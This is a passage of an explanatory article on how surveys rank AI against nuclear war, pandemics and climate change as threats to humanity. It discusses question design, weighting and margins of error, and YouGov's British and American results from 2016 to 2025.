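# How the public ranks AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a threat to humanity

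## What the surveys ask and how to read a ranking

Since 2016 pollsters have asked the public which dangers could end humanity or cause a global disaster. Artificial intelligence (AI) is usually one option among several, beside nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid strikes, and the answers produce a ranking of what people fear most. The results for AI vary widely. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found 46% of American adult citizens at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Three days after that poll closed, the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran its own and estimated that 4% of American adults thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction. The figures differ because the two organisations asked different questions, so readers need to know the question to interpret either result.

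### Four forms of question

A threat's share is the percentage of respondents who choose it, name it or express concern about it. Its rank is its position when the options in one survey are ordered from highest share to lowest. Both depend on how the question allows people to answer.

A rating question asks about each threat separately. YouGov's 46% comes from a question of this kind. The company asked how concerned people were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", did the same for eight other threats, and added together the people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. Respondents could be concerned about all nine threats, and one in ten Americans were.

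In a single-choice question, respondents pick one threat from a list. Rethink Priorities asked, "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" The shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so a larger share for one threat leaves less for the others, and AI's share excludes people who consider it a close second.

The up-to-three question falls between these. YouGov (2022) showed British adults ten possible causes, from nuclear war to an alien invasion, and asked them to "select up to three" as "the most likely to cause human extinction". The shares can total as much as 300%, but they normally total much less because people need not use all their picks.

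An open-ended question gives people no list of answers to choose from. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks public awareness of the danger from AI, asks people to write down three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", the most probable first. Someone then has to sort the answers, and the sorting rules affect the result. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, for example, but not "technology". Leaving out the list can also make a large difference to the result. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, and 58% chose the economy when it was on a list, compared with 35% who named it when there was no list.

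Rating questions measure either concern, which is how worried a person is about a threat, or likelihood, which is how probable the person thinks it is. The two are easy to confuse. YouGov's April 2023 poll measured both, and the rankings differed. An "act of God" came third by likelihood but sixth by concern, perhaps because people see little point in worrying about one. Concern is also vaguer. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents who say they are concerned might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, that thinking about it makes them anxious, or some mixture of these.

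Some surveys ask about extinction, the end of the human species, and others about catastrophe, a global disaster that humanity may survive. The difference should matter most for climate change. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its commentary on the YouGov poll, *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, counts climate change among the world's most pressing problems but judges it unlikely to kill everyone. A respondent who reasoned the same way would rank it high in a survey about catastrophe and low in one about extinction. Probably few respondents are this careful. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' report suspected that some people use the question to signal what everyone ought to be worrying about now, or pick what a good person on their political side would pick.

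Some questions also set a time horizon, a period within which the disaster would have to happen. The length of that period can change the answer a great deal. In YouGov's poll, 18% of Americans thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% thought it was within a thousand years. The Existential Risk Observatory sets the limit at 100 years. YouGov's question about the likelihood of extinction from AI set no limit, so respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, as Rethink Priorities noted.

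### Samples, weights and margins of error

YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory all recruit from opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to take surveys. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, but YouGov decides whom to invite to each survey. Volunteers are not a cross-section of the country, so the pollster has to make them resemble one. For its American samples, YouGov (2026) says it first draws a random sample from the target population, which serves as a template for the mix of ages, education levels and regions. It then matches each person in the template with one or more panel members who have similar characteristics, and those members answer the survey.

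Weighting corrects the imbalances that remain. YouGov's British survey of January 2022 had 1,747 respondents, of whom 162 were aged 18 to 24. That was too few for the age group's share of the population, so YouGov counted them as 190, giving each an average weight of about 1.17. The survey also had too many women, so YouGov counted their 981 answers as 898. Rethink Priorities, which recruits through the paid survey platform Prolific, uses a more elaborate method. It fits a statistical model of how answers vary with age, education, income, party and other characteristics, then uses the census-based make-up of the population to predict how the whole country would answer.

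These methods cannot correct for a difference that the pollster does not measure, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges in the methods statement for its April 2023 poll. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by random sampling with reliable official figures on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting. The remaining error averaged 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the randomly recruited panels. No official figure exists for how many people fear extinction, so the test can only be suggestive here, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in poll results.

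The margin of error covers something narrower: the range within which a survey's figure may differ from the population's through chance in sampling. At the customary 95% level of confidence, the margin for a simple random sample is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of respondents. YouGov's 46% came from 1,000 people. Multiplying 0.46 by 0.54 and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.00025; the square root of that is about 0.016, and 1.96 times the root is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The 46% therefore stands for something between 43% and 49%. The same sum for Rethink Priorities' 4%, from 2,444 people, gives a margin of less than one point. Chance in sampling cannot account for the distance between the two polls.

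In practice the uncertainty is greater than the formula suggests, because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others'. The UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *UMass Lowell / YouGov Survey of American Adults* (2026) also had 1,000 respondents, but its margin after adjustment for weighting was 4.05 points, about what a simple random sample of 590 people would give. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), also restricts the term "margin of sampling error" to surveys in which every participant had a known chance of selection, which excludes opt-in panels. In a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer quoted the association's verdict that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample is "misleading". YouGov still reports one, and it is probably best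 treated as a minimum for the true uncertainty.

### Share and rank

A ranking depends on the gaps between threats, and each gap is less certain than either of the shares being compared. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* puts the margin for one candidate's lead over another at roughly double the margin for a single candidate, since support that one gains by chance the other tends to lose. The effect is usually weaker where respondents can choose both threats, but it remains. In the British survey of January 2022, nuclear war came first with 43% and climate change second with 42%, a gap too small to show which the British public as a whole put first. American television networks had the same problem before the 2016 election, when they used polling averages to decide which Republicans could take part in prime-time debates. Tenths of a point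 separated some candidates, and as AAPOR observes, the polls could not establish their order with any confidence.

A threat's share can also change without its rank changing. Russia invaded Ukraine a month after that British survey, and when YouGov repeated the question, the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%. Its rank stayed the same because it was already first. A large gap between threats can have the same effect. In January 2022, AI tied for seventh place with 7%, while the threat above it, the dying out of the bees, had 16%. AI's share could have doubled and AI would still have been seventh. A threat can also rise in rank without gaining support if the threats above it lose support. AI's share, tracked across surveys that repeat the same question and list, is therefore a better first guide than its rank to whether the public has become more worried about AI.

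Comparing ranks across different lists is even riskier. AI came fifth in both American polls of April 2023, but that was fifth of nine threats in YouGov's poll and last of five in Rethink Priorities'. The choice of entries matters as much as their number. YouGov listed nuclear weapons and world war separately, and both ranked above AI by concern, so AI might well have come fourth if they had been a single option.

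The two polls' rankings are easier to compare using only the threats on both lists, which are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI. In YouGov's poll, AI ranks fourth of these five by concern, ahead of asteroids, but last by likelihood, which is closer to what Rethink Priorities asked. AI also ranks last in Rethink Priorities' poll. The two polls differ much less in how they order these threats than their figures of 46% and 4% suggest.

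### AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

Six weeks after the two polls, the comparison between AI and older threats became major news. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained in KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction,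 experts say in new warning* that the statement was kept to one sentence to unite scientists who might disagree about which risks were most likely or how to prevent them.

The statement does not mention climate change. The Center gave no reason for this in the statement or its press release, and the words "such as" leave room for other risks. Hostility to the climate cause is probably not the reason, since the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. The omission makes it awkward to compare the statement with surveys, though. The British public's top three in January 2022 were nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but the statement names only nuclear war and pandemics alongside AI.

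Pollsters have since reused the sentence as a survey question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with it. That result doesn't show how voters rank the threats, because a voter can want AI to be a global priority "alongside" nuclear war and still think nuclear war is far more likely to kill everyone.

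AI campaigners and policymakers care about these numbers because they take them as a sign of what the public wants done. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) appealed to "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. Rethink Priorities (2024) said it studied British opinion because public perception bears on how to talk to people about the risk and may determine whether AI policy proposals are viable. The Existential Risk Observatory believes that greater awareness makes regulation significantly more likely.

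The two polls of April 2023 show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of figure. 80,000 Hours took the 46% as a hint that it could worry less about sounding like science fiction. Rethink Priorities concluded from its own results, including the 4%, that AI was not yet prominent among the threats people see to humanity's existence, and that more extreme positions on AI might have little mass appeal. Yet in the same poll 70% supported regulating AI through a federal agency, so a low rank evidently does not mean that people are indifferent to policy. Likewise, in the British survey of January 2022, only 7% chose robots or AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction, but 43% thought the government should be drawing up a contingency plan for them.

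## Britain from 2016 to 2025: choosing up to three likely causes of extinction

The January 2022 survey was one of at least five since 2016 in which YouGov asked adults in Great Britain to choose, from a list, up to three threats most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov kept the limit of three and hardly changed the list, so the results can be compared directly.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who picked each threat. A dash means that the articles on that wave do not give the figure.

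| | Sept 2016 | Jan 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | May–June 2023 | Jan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,581 | 1,747 | – | 2,076 | 2,225 |
| Nuclear war | 38 | 43 | 61 | 55 | about two thirds |
| Climate change | 31 | 42 | 41 | 38 | – |
| A pandemic | 27 | 30 | – | 29 | – |
| A meteor or asteroid | 26 | 25 | – | – | – |
| An extreme seismic event | – | 23 | – | – | – |
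| The bees dying out | – | 16 | – | – | – |
| A solar flare | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| Robots / artificial intelligence | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 | – |
| A religious apocalypse | 8 | 5 | – | – | – |
| An alien invasion | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| A zombie outbreak | 2 | not on the list | – | – | – |
| AI's rank | 9th of 11 | joint 7th of 10 | about 7th | probably 6th | – |

### From 2016 to January 2022

YouGov ran the first wave on 11 and 12 September 2016. The dates and sample size come from Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes (3708)*, an entry in a catalogue of British surveys that touch on religion. The catalogue includes the poll because a religious apocalypse was one of the options. More respondents chose that option (8%) than AI (5%). Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* ranks the lower half of the list, where only zombies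 and aliens came below AI.

YouGov later confirmed that people could choose up to three threats in its 2016 poll, which is why the top four shares add up to 122%. Curtis (2016), who wrote up the results for YouGov in *Brits agree with Donald Trump*, made it sound like a single-choice question by describing the 38% as people who believed nuclear war "will be the most likely cause of human extinction".

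Some of the 95% who did not choose AI may still have considered it a threat, but thought three other causes of extinction were more likely. Six months earlier, YouGov had surveyed more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association, and 36% thought the rise of AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016).

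By January 2022 AI had risen from 5% to 7% and from ninth place to joint seventh, but its support had changed very little. With simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, and rounding could account for much of the rest. AI rose in the ranking mainly because causes that had been above it moved down. The religious apocalypse fell from 8% to 5%, and the solar flare, which had been ahead of AI in 2016, was now level with it.

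YouGov's tables suggest that AI did badly in 2022 not only because people had used up their picks on bigger threats. The shares for all the options, including "other", add up to 203%, out of a possible 300%. Leaving out the 14% who answered "don't know", respondents made about 2.4 picks each. Many therefore had a pick left and did not use it on AI.

Respondents had also just read the words "artificial intelligence". In YouGov's tables, the list of causes follows a broader question, which asked whether human extinction would more likely result from "technology (e.g. artificial intelligence or nuclear weaponry)" or from "an environmental cause (e.g. climate change or an asteroid)". Of those asked, 27% chose technology, 51% chose an environmental cause and 22% did not know.

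The result seems odd because nuclear war then topped the list with 43%, so at least 16% of respondents must have picked it without having just chosen technology. Some of them may see nuclear war as a failure of politics rather than technology. Others may have thought nuclear war likely, but the environmental dangers together more likely. That would fit the rest of the survey, in which nuclear war and AI totalled 50 points, against 113 for climate change, asteroids, seismic events, bees and solar flares. Either way, the 27% is a poor measure of worry about AI, because it doesn't show how many of those people had AI in mind, and the list suggests that far more of them were thinking of nuclear weapons.

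The answers also differed by party. Among people who had voted Conservative in 2019, 31% chose technology and 44% chose an environmental cause, compared with 22% and 63% of Labour voters. Conservative voters were also somewhat more likely to pick AI from the list (10%) than Labour voters (6%) or Liberal Democrat voters (3%). The split over climate change was larger, with 61% of Labour voters picking it compared with 30% of Conservative voters.

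### Nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine

YouGov repeated the question soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It published the results on 10 March but later referred to a figure from February 2022, which suggests that it did the interviews in the last days of that month. The share choosing nuclear war therefore rose from 43% to 61% in about five weeks.

YouGov reported that the other causes were "effectively unchanged", with climate change at 41%, down from 42%. Because respondents could choose up to three causes, someone who chose only climate change and a pandemic in January could add nuclear war in February without dropping either. In a single-choice question, AI might have lost part of its 7% without anyone becoming less worried about it.

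The increase lasted beyond the first weeks of the invasion. In mid-2023, 55% of respondents still picked nuclear war, twelve points more than before the invasion, and about two thirds picked it in January 2025. Because the fighting in Ukraine continued and kept the subject in the news, the series cannot show how long the fear would have lasted without the war.

A big news event does not always have this effect. Covid-19 killed millions of people between the waves of 2016 and January 2022, but the share of Britons picking a pandemic only went from 27% to 30%, a change that YouGov put within the margin of error. YouGov also asked what the response to Covid-19 had done to people's confidence that humanity would survive a threat of extinction. Only 19% said it had gone up, and 25% said it had gone down, which counts against the possible explanation that watching humanity survive a pandemic had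 reassured people. The pandemic's share may also have jumped in the spring of 2020 and fallen back by 2022, which the series would have missed because it had no wave in between.

### AI's ten points by June 2023

YouGov next asked the question on 31 May and 1 June 2023, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency*. The timing matters because the Center for AI Safety had released its statement about extinction on 30 May, and the warning was in the headlines when YouGov began interviewing the next day.

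AI's share was now 17%, up from 7%. The margin of error on that difference would be about two points for simple random samples, so the rise is real even with a generous allowance for the weaknesses of an opt-in panel. YouGov (2023) added that AI was the only option to have gained in the previous 15 months. It must have been comparing with the wave after the invasion, since nuclear war's 55% was well above its January 2022 level.

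AI probably came sixth in 2023, with 17%, though YouGov's article does not give its rank. The dying out of the bees was one place above AI in January 2022, with 16%. YouGov found that share effectively unchanged after the invasion, and it did not rise afterwards, so AI had probably just overtaken it. For AI to come fifth, the share choosing seismic events would have had to fall by more than six points from 23%. AI's share had therefore more than doubled since January 2022, while its rank had probably improved by only one place. The gap between AI and pandemics, in third place, is a better measure of the change. It narrowed from 23 points in January 2022 to 12 in 2023.

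Nuclear war's share rose by more points, but AI's rose far more in proportion to its starting level. The rise for AI is much harder to explain. YouGov polled a month before the invasion and again just after it, and no other event of that size happened in between. But it has no figures for AI between early 2022 and the end of May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that gap, in November 2022, and the public warnings followed. YouGov wrote that concern had "suddenly increased after six years of tracking", but it is impossible to tell from two waves fifteen months apart whether the increase was sudden or gradual.

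The 17% has two possible explanations, and probably both are partly true. People may have been growing more worried since they first saw what ChatGPT could do, in which case the figure reflects a fairly settled opinion. Or much of the rise may date from the last two days, when a sentence about extinction that mentioned AI, pandemics and nuclear war was widely reported and YouGov then asked people to choose causes of extinction from a list that included all three. In that case, the share could have dropped back within weeks. Asking the question again in July 2023 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the next known wave came nearly twenty months later.

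Two other results from 2023 make AI's rise look more modest. First, the proportion of people who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime hardly moved, staying between 9% and 11%. People can change which causes they pick from the list without coming to think extinction is any nearer. Second, other causes lost about as much as AI gained, whereas nuclear war's rise in 2022 had not been offset in this way. Between the wave after the invasion and the one in 2023, nuclear war lost six points, climate change three and pandemics perhaps one. This would fit people switching some of their picks to AI, but it may be a coincidence, since YouGov did not interview the same people each time and fear of nuclear war may simply have been easing.

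### Contingency plans

In each wave up to 2023, YouGov also asked whether the government should be "developing realistic contingency plans" for the threats on the list. People could support plans for as many threats as they liked, so this works as a rating question. The table shows the percentage in favour. The 2016 figures for pandemics, climate change and nuclear war are approximate, worked out from the changes YouGov reported in 2022.

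| A plan for | Sept 2016 | Jan 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 73 | 84 | 87 |
| Climate change | 75 | 81 | 82 |
| Nuclear war | 76 | 79 | 88 |
| The bees dying out | over 50 | 72 | – |
| An extreme seismic event | over 50 | 61 | 64 |
| A meteor or asteroid | over 50 | 57 | 62 |
| A solar flare | – | 46 | – |
| Robots / artificial intelligence | 27 | 43 | 64 |
| A religious apocalypse | – | 20 | – |
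| An alien invasion | – | 15 | – |

AI rose much more on this question than on the list question, and the rise began earlier. Support for an AI plan grew by 16 points between 2016 and January 2022, the largest change for any threat, while the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction grew by two points. So British opinion on AI was already shifting well before ChatGPT. The shift barely showed in the list question, presumably because many people were becoming more worried about AI without putting it in their top three.

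AI gained a further 21 points between January 2022 and June 2023. It had been eighth of ten, behind solar flares. In 2023 it was level with earthquakes and volcanoes and two points above asteroids. That makes it joint fifth if support for a plan to save the bees held up, and joint fourth if that support fell below 64%. AI climbed more places here than in the list question partly because the threats in the middle of this ranking are close together. There is a wide gap above them, and AI was still 18 points behind climate change.

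The 64% who wanted a plan for AI may not all have had extinction in mind, since some may have been thinking of job losses or accidents. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a plan, and some seem to say yes to almost anything. In January 2022, 15% wanted the government to prepare for an alien invasion, though only 2% had picked one as a likely cause of extinction. News coverage probably raised support for an AI plan too, because the Center for AI Safety had just called for action on AI, which is close to what this question asks about. But support for the other plans with known figures rose by one to nine points over the same period, so a general rise in support for preparation can explain only a small part of AI's 21-point rise.

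Responses to the three news events also look different in this question. Covid-19 hardly changed the number of people who named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction, but support for a pandemic plan rose by 11 points between 2016 and 2022. A disaster can be worth preparing for even if it could not kill everyone. The invasion of Ukraine raised the share of people naming nuclear war as a likely cause by 18 points. It raised support for a nuclear war plan by eight points, but that support was already near the top and had little room to grow. Support for an AI plan rose more than the share of people naming AI as a likely cause.

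Groups of voters can rank in opposite orders on the two questions. In January 2022 Liberal Democrats were the least likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction, at 3%, and the most likely to want a plan for it, at 54%. Conservatives picked AI most often, but only 39% of them wanted a plan. The sample included 156 Liberal Democrats, so their 54% has a margin of error of about eight points, but chance would not easily produce so wide a gap between the parties. Support for government planning evidently differs between parties more than fear of AI does.

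### January 2025 and after

YouGov asked about the list again on 20 and 21 January 2025, with 2,225 respondents, according to Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events (4387)*. Field (2025) calls the survey a "restudy" in *Counting Religion in Britain, January 2025*. YouGov's *Nuclear weapons* polling page lists the results under 28 January.

Only the nuclear figure is available from this wave. It comes from *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* by Shawcroft, a vice-chair of the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who wrote about the poll to argue against nuclear weapons. She reports that two thirds of respondents picked nuclear war, that Londoners picked climate change almost as often as nuclear war, and that supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK picked an asteroid strike more often than climate change. (Conservative voters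 had already picked the two equally often in January 2022, at 30% each.) She does not give a share for AI.

Nuclear war's gain since 2023 does not indicate what share of people chose AI in January 2025. In the wave after the invasion, nuclear war gained 18 points while AI's share did not change, so by January 2025 AI could have risen, fallen or stayed at 17%. The two readings of the 2023 result therefore remain unresolved. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) falls between the 2023 and 2025 waves and estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, but its respondents had no list to choose from, so the figure is not evidence of a fall from 17%.

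The latest known British wave of the list question is from January 2025. YouGov has since published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and in September 2026 it asked people whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. However, answers to a question about AI alone can't be used to rank it against other threats. YouGov's *The Rapture poll results*, from 2025, has newer answers to the list question, with the same wording and limit of three picks, but from Americans.

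## The United States in 2025: the same question asked twice in six weeks

YouGov asked Americans the up-to-three question twice in 2025, using the British wording and the same eleven threats, including zombies, as in the first British survey of 2016. The first time was in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August. The second was in a survey of 1,101 adult citizens on 25–27 September about the Rapture, the belief that at the end of the world some people will go straight to heaven while others stay on Earth.

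The table gives the percentage of respondents who picked each threat. The last column shows the smallest change that sampling error would be unlikely to explain, at the 95% confidence level.

| | August 2025 | September 2025 | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55 | 51 | −4 | 5.4 |
| Climate change | 34 | 35 | +1 | 5.2 |
| A pandemic | 26 | 26 | 0 | 4.8 |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22 | 25 | +3 | 4.6 |
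| Robots / artificial intelligence | 16 | 12 | −4 | 3.8 |
| An extreme seismic event | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3.9 |
| A religious apocalypse | 12 | 14 | +2 | 3.7 |
| The bees dying out | 11 | 7 | −4 | 3.1 |
| A solar flare | 7 | 9 | +2 | 3.0 |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.7 |
| An alien invasion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Other | 5 | 7 | +2 | 2.6 |
| Don't know | 10 | 14 | +4 | 3.5 |
| AI's rank | 5th of 11 | 7th of 11 | | |

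The top four threats ranked in the same order both times. AI dropped from fifth to seventh and its share fell by a quarter, which would be a surprisingly large change of opinion in six weeks if it is real.

### Did AI's share fall?

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for August and 3.9 for September, both adjusted for weighting. These are the margins for a share of 50%, where the margin is widest, so they are too generous for a share as small as AI's. They do reveal each survey's effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would have the same margin. With the margin m written as a fraction, the effective size is

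n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m²

For August, m is 0.038 and n is about 665. For September, m is 0.039 and n is about 630. Weighting therefore reduced each survey's effective sample size by roughly two fifths. Calculating n from the spread of the weights, which YouGov also publishes, gives nearly the same results (about 654 and 624).

The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is the margin of error divided by 1.96. With these effective sample sizes, it is 1.4 points for AI's 16% in August and 1.3 points for its 12% in September. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.9 points, which gives a margin of error of 3.8 points. The four-point fall is only just larger. If opinion had not changed, two surveys of this kind would still differ by four points or more about 4% of the time.

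Rounding makes even this doubtful. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so August's 16% could be between 15.5% and 16.5%, and September's 12% between 11.5% and 12.5%. The fall could therefore be anywhere from three percentage points, which chance would produce about 12% of the time, to five, which chance would produce about 1% of the time.

Another reason for caution is that the share for bees also fell by four points. By the same test, that fall is better evidence of a real change than AI's, because small shares vary less by chance. Yet no obvious event in those six weeks would have reassured Americans about bees. Testing eleven threats at the 95% level gives a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm, and the fall for bees looks like one. This doesn't settle whether AI's fall is real, since a reader of these surveys would have singled out AI beforehand, but it shows how easily a four-point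 fall can appear by chance in data like these.

The share of people answering "don't know" also rose, from 10% to 14% in September, but this accounts for perhaps half a point of AI's fall. Among those who gave an answer, the share picking AI still fell from about 18% to 14%.

If opinion did not change between the two waves, the best estimate combines them and puts AI at 14%, give or take about two points. That would rank it sixth, between seismic events at 15% and a religious apocalypse at 13%. AI's exact rank is uncertain in either wave. In August it led seismic events by one point, but it would have needed a lead of about four to rule out chance. In September it trailed them by only three. AI was clearly behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids in both waves. The gap to asteroids, the nearest of the four, was six points in August and thirteen in September.

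### What respondents may have answered first

The question's position also differed between the two waves. It comes first in the August results, before a series of questions about AI, and eleventh and last in the September results, after questions about God, life after death, the Bible, the Book of Revelation and people who predict the end of the world. Earlier questions can affect later answers by putting a subject in people's minds, so the September respondents may have been thinking about religion when they reached the list.

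If so, a religious apocalypse should have gained most, but it rose by only two points, well within the margin of error. The news could have had the same effect as the questions. The poll began two days after 23 September, when some people had claimed the Rapture would happen, and 49% of respondents had heard at least a little about those claims. Even together, the questions and the news seem to have done little to raise the religious option, so they are unlikely to have drawn many respondents away from AI.

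The published order may not be the order in which people answered, though. YouGov left 66 questions out of the August results and 77 out of the September results, and it does not say what they were or where they appeared. If August respondents answered questions about AI before they saw the list, the 16% could be too high. The September results contain no other question about AI, but some of the 77 omitted questions may have been about it. A difference in question order and chance could each explain part of the fall, but the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

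The method also differed slightly. YouGov weighted the August sample by region but does not list region among the weights for September. This can hardly matter, because the two samples had almost the same regional make-up before weighting.

### Party and age

AI's rank depends a good deal on who is answering, mainly because groups differ on climate change. In August, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The table shows the percentage of each party and age group that picked AI and the percentage that picked climate change, with August first and September second.

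| | Respondents | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 406, 389 | 12, 9 | 56, 59 |
| Independents | 436, 418 | 18, 17 | 33, 35 |
| Republicans | 286, 294 | 18, 9 | 12, 11 |
| Aged 18–29 | 293, 292 | 21, 11 | 49, 47 |
| Aged 30–44 | 268, 285 | 18, 15 | 40, 35 |
| Aged 45–64 | 351, 319 | 15, 12 | 25, 27 |
| Aged 65 and over | 216, 205 | 11, 9 | 26, 34 |

Among Republicans in August, AI came fifth and climate change eighth as threats to human survival. Among Democrats, climate change tied with nuclear war for first and AI came sixth.

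In September, AI's share among Republicans had halved to 9%, putting it behind climate change at 11%. Weighting had reduced the effective size of the August sample of 286 Republicans to about 170, so AI's six-point lead over climate change that month had a margin of error of roughly eight points. Across both waves, Republicans put the two threats about level. The gap between the parties on climate change, however, was 44 points in August and 48 in September, far too large and steady to be due to chance.

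It is much less clear whether the parties differ over AI itself. Republicans picked it more often than Democrats by six points in August, with a margin of error of about seven, and in September the two were equal. Republicans were also more likely in August to feel negative about AI in general (43%, compared with 34% of Democrats), which suggests that the August difference may not have been pure chance. But picks from a list are a poor way to compare the parties' fear of AI, because they also depend on how people see the other threats. Nuclear war and climate change made up about half of Democrats' picks in August but only a third of Republicans'. A Republican who doesn't pick climate change can pick asteroids, the apocalypse or AI instead, and may pick AI without fearing it any more than a Democrat does.

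The age figures changed just as abruptly. In August the share picking AI fell steadily with age, from 21% of people under 30 to 11% of those aged 65 and over. Six weeks later the share among under-30s was 11%, lower than among people aged 30 to 44 or 45 to 64. Among people aged 30 and over, the share fell with age in both waves, so there may be a modest decline with age that the under-30s' result obscured in September.

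AI's share fell by nine points among Republicans and ten among the under-30s. Each fall would pass the significance test if it were the only one examined, but these were two of the larger falls among the 21 groups YouGov reports, by sex, age, race, party, vote, income and region. Results for other groups give some reason to doubt them. Most Republicans presumably voted for Donald Trump in 2024, yet AI's share fell by only five points among Trump voters, from 18% to 13%. It fell from 25% to 14% in the Northeast but rose from 11% to 13% in the West, with no obvious reason for the regional difference. AI's share fell in 20 of the 21 groups, but each set of groups divides up the same respondents, so these are not 20 independent confirmations.

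For a group of 200 to 300 people in these surveys, the margin of error on a share near 20% is about six or seven points. A difference in AI's share between two such groups doesn't deserve much attention unless it is at least around eight or nine points and, preferably, appears in both waves. No party or age difference in AI's share is that large in both waves.

### Other countries and other waves

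The August survey was the American part of a larger YouGov study, which asked the same question in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The share picking robots or AI ranged from 9% to 16%, with the American figure at the top of that range. The share picking nuclear war ranged from 53% to 65%, and Americans, at 55%, were among the less likely to pick it. In a YouGov research paper on attitudes to AI and social media, English, Posthofen and colleagues give the averages for the nine countries as 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic and 13% for AI, which was one point behind the option about bees.

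The study also covered Britain, so it adds a wave to the British series after the one in January 2025. The British share for AI was at most 16%, compared with 17% in mid-2023, so it had not grown and may have fallen.

English and colleagues conclude from the averages that the public seems unlikely to consider AI an existential threat. The question doesn't fully support that conclusion, since people can worry about AI without picking it. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring survey of 1,099 American adults, found that 45% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

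YouGov labels the list question "Tracking" in its August tables but not in its September tables. The label suggests that YouGov had asked Americans the question before, but no earlier American wave is known, and YouGov's April 2023 poll used rating questions instead. The label may have come with the question from Britain, where YouGov has tracked the answers since 2016.

No American survey after September 2025 is known to have asked the list question. The question is not in the published results of the spring 2026 survey, although it may be among the 55 questions YouGov left out. The known American data therefore consist of two readings taken six weeks apart in 2025, which cannot show whether AI has climbed the list since 2023.

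A new wave would be especially useful now, because liberals' and conservatives' views on AI have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals may not have increased AI's share in the list question by much. In both waves of 2025, more than half of Democrats picked nuclear war and more than half picked climate change. Many of them would have only one pick left, which could go to AI, pandemics or asteroids.

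## The United States in April 2023: nine threats rated one by one

Respondents who can pick only three threats may have to leave out one that worries them. YouGov avoided this problem two years earlier, on 7–11 April 2023, by asking 1,000 American adult citizens about each of nine threats separately. The survey was its second attempt that month to measure fear of extinction from AI, and it designed the questions largely in response to complaints about the first.

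### Two polls with the same result

At the start of April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults first whether AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, then whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and finally how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. On the last question, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…*, 2023).

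Critics objected that before the last question, respondents had read the pause question, which mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no opposing view. Other critics doubted that the answers meant much, because people who have barely thought about a subject are easily swayed and may never act on what they tell a pollster.

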